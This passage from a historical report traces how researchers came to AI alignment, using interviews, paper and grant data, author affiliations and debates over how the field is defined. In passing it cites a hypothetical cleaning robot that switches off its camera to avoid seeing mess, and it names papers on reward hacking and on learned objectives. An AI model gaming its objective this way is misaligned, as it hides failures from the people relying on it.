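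Academics also discounted the people who made the argument. They dismissed Bostrom's book because it was philosophy. Russell should have been harder to dismiss, since he had co-written the field's main textbook. He thought the whole field needed "a fundamental reorientation", according to the abstract for his 2015 talk at CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk. But people in Krueger's circle wrote him off as a practitioner of old-fashioned AI, from before learning systems took over. Deep learning researchers listened to Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who all played down the risk at the time. After decades as outsiders, the three had just seen their methods start to work, so it was a bad time to ask them whether that success was a good thing.

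Steinhardt told Luke Muehlhauser in January 2014 that cultural distance and differences in communication style might be a bigger problem for MIRI than the number of steps in its argument. According to MIRI's record, Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a paper on trustworthy autonomous programs in the plainer terms Steinhardt preferred, but that some people were not excited about that framing. Both sides therefore knew by early 2014 that the way the community presented its ideas put academics off, but it took another two years for Amodei, Steinhardt and their co-authors to publish a version that machine learning researchers would read.

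Open hostility faded around 2016. Alignment's new respectability made it safer for people like Krueger to work on it, but other researchers still had little reason to join them. Krueger found their new reaction almost stranger than the hostility. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult and politely changing the subject.

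### The growth after 2020

Language models gave machine learning researchers a reason to work on alignment. Around 2020, systems like OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many of the things that later made chatbots popular, but getting them to do so took specialised skill. They had learned to continue any text, so they did not reliably answer questions. Getting a model to do what the user wanted became a technical problem with commercial value, and the methods that worked came partly from alignment research, including work on learning from people's judgements.

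Krueger thinks this is why most later researchers took up alignment. In his view, few were worried about extinction, and surprisingly few were curious, although he considers the problems fundamental puzzles of the kind scientists usually love. Within a few years, the standard view went from denying that there was an alignment problem to treating the problem as obvious but not a threat to humanity's existence. Nearly all the safety papers counted from 2020 to 2025 appeared at machine learning and language conferences, and few were about catastrophe, which fits his account.

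Most of these people are not alignment researchers in the sense that requires some concern about very capable AI. Someone who trains a chatbot to follow instructions because customers want it has entered a neighbouring field that uses the same methods. Machine learning is now by far the largest route into alignment if these people are counted, but the number who came that way is far smaller if they are left out. Krueger had reason to care about this distinction. He had helped write a research agenda on training systems with a learned model of what people want, and had insisted on including the caveat that the method can make a system more useful without giving anyone good grounds to trust it.

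A second group appeared from 2021, when professors who had been in AI at least as long as Krueger began telling him that they were seriously worried about human extinction and asking what they should do. They already had their training and positions, and became convinced of the risk by what they had seen language models do. This is the clearest example of the academic route, which seems to have become common only after Ethan Perez and Dan Hendrycks had started their doctorates. It is hard to say how common, because Krueger was known for holding these views and worried colleagues were probably more likely to seek him out. In 2023 he initiated a public statement on the risk of extinction, which many leading AI researchers signed.

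Students no longer need much persuading to work on safety. Saphra told Transformer in December 2025 that it was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and that academia was "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years.

But by the time universities wanted to do this research, much of it had moved to companies. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no computer science department could afford, and many researchers felt they had to work at a company to study the best systems. Krueger told Transformer that academics can feel their work is less relevant without access to the models, although some company employees reported having little more access than academics did. Pay also draws researchers to companies, since the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the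 median technical salary at OpenAI. Students who become interested in alignment at a university may therefore have to leave to work on it.

The distance is partly by choice. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason would have made sense in 2013, when the people working on the problem could fit in a room. By 2023, staying out of those venues meant that a newcomer from a machine learning department might never come across their work.

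Many researchers post on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where they can get detailed comments quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in this field. To join the Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and its moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient. The site suggests posting good work first on LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. This applies even to a professor who came to alignment through language models and has never read Yudkowsky.

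## What papers, grants and staff lists show

Papers, grant lists and staff lists were written at the time, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. They are good evidence of who worked where and on what, but they rarely show what brought a person there.

### Alignment writing up to 2022

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues analysed 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a site where scientists post papers, often before peer review. On 21 March 2022, they downloaded every Forum post except meetup announcements.

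arXiv has no section for alignment, so they had to decide which papers counted. They started from a 2020 bibliography and added papers from two other lists, from a newsletter about alignment and from their own reading. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind kept one of the two lists, and the other was an annual review of the field that appears on the Forum. Even the arXiv papers were therefore mostly ones that people close to the community had noticed. If a professor had worked on the same problems without any of these people hearing of it, her papers would be missing.

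The records start around 2012, but nearly all the growth came late, so they contain little about people who entered the field before 2017. Kirchner and colleagues found fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 and more than 400 a year by 2022. The Forum opened only in 2018, so part of the jump comes from people posting things there that they would earlier have put in an email or said at a workshop.

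They then used a program to sort the articles into five groups by similarity of wording, looked at who had written the articles in each group, and named the groups.

| Group | Mostly on | Most frequent authors (articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Forum | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94) |
| Value alignment | Forum | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29) |
| AI governance | Forum | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11) |
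| Agent alignment | arXiv | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29) |
| Tool alignment | arXiv | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14) |

Researchers published theory mostly on the Forum and experiments mostly on arXiv. Where they published seems to have depended more on what they worked on than on whether they entered the field through the community or academia. Stuart Armstrong, by far the most frequent author in the two largest Forum groups, had an Oxford doctorate and a job at FHI. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads one of the arXiv groups, had ties to effective altruism by 2012.

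The agent alignment group includes Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, Berkeley professors who work on robots and reinforcement learning. Levine is one of only six people in the collection with more than 60 articles. Much of that work would have been done even if nobody had worried about superintelligence. Whether he counts as one of the period's most productive alignment researchers or as a researcher in a neighbouring field depends on how alignment is defined.

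Counting articles also gives different results from counting people, because most Forum posts have one author while some arXiv papers have more than sixty. The five most frequent authors in alignment foundations account for up to 45% of its articles, so an article count there mostly measures how often a few people posted. Counting names would be equally misleading in arXiv's favour, since the sixtieth author of a paper may have contributed very little to it.

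The number of arXiv papers in Kirchner and colleagues' collection fell sharply after 2019, and they suspected that they had missed recent ones. They trained a classifier to tell their 707 papers from 1,679 others that those papers cited. Given one paper of each kind, it would rank the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it on arXiv's main AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above a cutoff. With these included, their arXiv count grew about as fast as the Forum's.

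This step alone cut the Forum's share of the combined collection from 75% to about 30%. The classifier uses only the title and abstract, so it can identify papers that resemble alignment research, but a roboticist who wants a machine to learn from demonstrations may write almost the same abstract as a researcher who fears extinction.

### The 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute's first round of grants is the best early list of people whom someone paid to work on AI safety. Nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 won, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The totals it has published for the round vary from $6.5 million to $7.1 million. The individual sums in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6,704,830, and they divide like this by the institution printed next to each name:

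| Recipient's institution | Grants | Sum | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 29 | $5,757,693 | 86% |
| MIRI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism | 4 | $530,737 | 8% |
| Other institutes and non-profits | 4 | $416,400 | 6% |

The university rows include five people who already had ties to the community or to FHI: Nick Bostrom and Owain Evans at Oxford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, Ramana Kumar at Cambridge, and Steinhardt, whose grant to Stanford paid for a summer programme that CFAR ran. With them included, the field in 2015 looks overwhelmingly academic. Moving them out of the university rows cuts the university share to 58% and raises the community's to 36%.

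Most of that change comes from Bostrom's $1.5 million grant, which was for a centre on AI strategy and policy, not alignment research. Without it, the community's share is 18%, even with the other four moved. This one grant can therefore double the share, and there are good reasons both to count it and to leave it out.

Open Philanthropy, which put $1,186,000 into the round, reviewed the results about eighteen months after the projects began. It counted eight grants to people or organisations within effective altruism, and two more to CFAR and its summer programme. That makes ten of the 37 grants, compared with four when counted by the institutions printed in the grant list. Open Philanthropy did not name the eight, but its staff knew most of these people and could judge better than anyone working from the list.

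People with community ties also had some influence on who won the grants. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel and argued for eleven proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thought the ten would probably have failed without him. Daniel Dewey, who had been at FHI, helped run the competition. The list of winners therefore partly reflects these people's choices, though this doesn't mean that they favoured friends.

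For the other 27 or so, it is unclear whether the money brought anyone into the field. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about projects that mentioned safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Many of the grants averaged about $60,000 a year, which is less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost and not much money to change a career with. The Future of Life Institute credited the round with 43 peer-reviewed papers, but existing projects relabelled as safety work would also have produced papers.

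Some later careers suggest that the grants went to people who stayed in the field. Long Ouyang, then at a small research non-profit, won $99,750 to study programs that work out what a user means from a few examples. In 2022 he was first author of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions from human feedback. The two subjects are close enough that he might have done the later work without the grant, and it is impossible to tell from the records whether he would have.

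### Five papers and their authors

Five well-known papers show how much an author's printed affiliation can leave out. "Corrigibility" (2015) is the off-switch paper that Armstrong wrote with Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), listed five research problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to save time, or switch off its camera to avoid seeing any mess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), used people's choices between short video clips to train programs. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided small test environments, laid out as grids, that score an agent's safety separately from its reward. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) argued that training could produce a system with an objective of its own.

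Here are the affiliations for the first four, counting an author once for each paper:

| Paper | MIRI | FHI | Companies | Universities | None given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concrete Problems | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Human Preferences | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Gridworlds | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

"Risks from Learned Optimization" doesn't suit a count of authors by institution. Scott Garrabrant worked at MIRI, but Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse were near the start of their careers, when people may change institution every year.

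Companies account for 17 of the 24 entries and MIRI for three. Someone who read only the title pages would conclude that MIRI started the subject in 2015 and that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI then took it over with their own staff.

Christiano's entries show what is wrong with classifying researchers by affiliation. He appears under Berkeley in the 2015 grant list and again on "Concrete Problems" in June 2016, although according to the paper's acknowledgements he did some of the work as a contractor for a non-profit and at OpenAI. A year later he appears under OpenAI. He would have counted as a university researcher and then as a company researcher within about two years. Neither label has much to do with how he came to alignment, because he had been posting on LessWrong since 2010.

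Nineteen people wrote these four papers. At least ten of them had earlier ties to LessWrong, MIRI, FHI, effective altruism or the Future of Life Institute, although only four listed MIRI or FHI as their affiliation. An earlier tie doesn't mean that someone entered the field through it. Shane Legg, for example, one of the ten, may have reached his views through his own theoretical work.

Acknowledgements often reveal more about researchers' connections than affiliations do. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, thanks Marcello Herreshoff and Jessica Taylor, who had both worked with MIRI, as well as Dewey, Krakovna and Holden Karnofsky. It also thanks machine learning researchers with no obvious link to any of these people. Yet the paper describes FHI and MIRI as part of a separate "Futurist Community" that had paid little attention to modern machine learning, which was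 a fair description of the two institutes' research but would be misleading as a description of who knew whom.

Citations are weaker evidence. Both 2017 papers cite *Superintelligence* on their opening pages when explaining why the problem matters, so each had at least one author who knew of the book. But academics cite famous books for many reasons, and a citation does not show that Bostrom persuaded anyone.

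Acknowledgements have become more useful as training programmes have spread. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a follow-up to the gridworlds paper, credits SPAR, an AI safety research programme. A historian could use them to trace who took part in which programme, though not why they applied.

### Staff lists

A staff list shows more of the people who did the work than a few papers do, but it also leaves out how they entered the field. A July 2017 list of OpenAI's safety team would show Amodei and Christiano as two people with scientific doctorates at a machine learning company, and would omit their earlier ties to the community.

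Author lists can partly fill the gaps in staff lists. "AI Safety Gridworlds" has eight authors, all of whom worked at DeepMind in November 2017, about twice as many people as its safety team had at the end of 2016. The team had probably grown, but some of the eight may also have worked mostly on other things. Membership of the Berkeley centre is harder to determine because much of its work came from doctoral students and interns. Alex Turner and Stephen Casper both started there as interns, and a staff list from the following year might not have included either.

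Comparing staff lists from different years can also make people who only changed jobs look like newcomers to the field. Suppose MIRI employs six researchers in 2015 and two of them move to OpenAI in 2016. The lists would show MIRI shrinking and OpenAI taking up alignment, though nobody had entered or left the field. Several key researchers made moves like this.

Spending figures exaggerate the effect of researchers moving from non-profits to companies. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* put the cost of each company researcher at about $300,000 a year, including computing, and estimated that a lightly funded researcher who moved from a non-profit to OpenAI would seem to cost about ten times as much. Spending on AI safety doubled from $3.3 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016, but the number of researchers probably grew by less.

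### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Every percentage here depends on how many people are counted as being in the field. As an invented example, suppose 40 people work on AI because they fear that it could cause human extinction, and 28 of them came by the community route. Another 160 work on reward learning, robustness (keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions) and interpretability for other reasons, and 800 more work on harms like bias and loss of privacy. None of these 960 came by the community route. The community route's share is then 70% of the first group, 14% of the first two groups combined, and 2.8% of all three.

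| Who counts (invented figures) | Researchers | Community route | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people motivated by extinction risk | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Also reward learning, robustness and interpretability | 200 | 28 | 14% |
| Also bias, privacy and similar harms | 1,000 | 28 | 3% |

Depending on how the field is defined, the same 28 people make up most of it or a negligible share, so two historians could agree about every individual career and still reach opposite conclusions about how researchers entered the field.

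The real grants of 2015 follow a similar pattern. Perhaps seven of the 37 were for getting advanced AI to pursue what people want. Four of those seven went to people with earlier ties to the community or FHI: Christiano, Evans, Kumar and Benya Fallenstein. Across the whole list, the share was about a quarter. Someone else might choose a slightly different seven, and with so few grants, one change would noticeably alter the comparison.

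Reward learning shows why someone might prefer the wider definition. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) uses a network to predict rewards for two clips of a program's behavior, then calculates the chance that a person will prefer the first, using a formula from a 1952 paper on ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as a group that had published in 2012 and 2014, and they cited others who had been training programs from human feedback since 2009.

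If alignment researchers are defined by the subject of their work, the people in those earlier groups, nearly all academics, were doing alignment research when MIRI had hardly any researchers. Defining them by motive would probably exclude most of those people. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington is harder to classify. In 1994 he co-wrote a paper urging AI researchers to formalize Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people, and in 2015 he won $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work on ethical planning. He was plainly worried about machines doing harm, but not necessarily about extinction.

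Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the widest definition. They count a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether that harm is biased hiring or a catastrophe. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked, but in practice treat bias and privacy as somebody else's subject. They argue for the best definition to use now, partly because the definition affects who gets funding and who advises governments. Even if they are right, their definition may be a poor guide to the field's history, because a researcher who began studying biased software in 2012 did not enter through any of the routes this report covers.

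People who define technical AI safety in roughly the same way still disagree about how many researchers work in it. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites estimates for 2022 of about 100, about 150, and between 100 and 200, and gives its own estimate of about 300.

The narrow definition, which counts only people worried that AI might cause extinction, suits the question of how people came to the problem, but it favours the community route. Before 2014 there were few places to learn about this risk except LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and FHI, so the definition selects many of their readers. The wider definition favours the university route just as strongly, because it adds people who were already in machine learning and did not need a reason to enter it.

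The narrow definition also requires knowing people's motives, and what they wrote at the time can understate or overstate their concern about AI risk. Amodei and colleagues wanted machine learning researchers to take them seriously, and wrote in "Concrete Problems" that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully. Sorting papers by stated motive might exclude it from the narrow field, though Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky about AI risk three years earlier. Applicants for the 2015 grants had the opposite incentive, since mentioning the dangers of advanced AI could help them win money even if those dangers didn't worry them.
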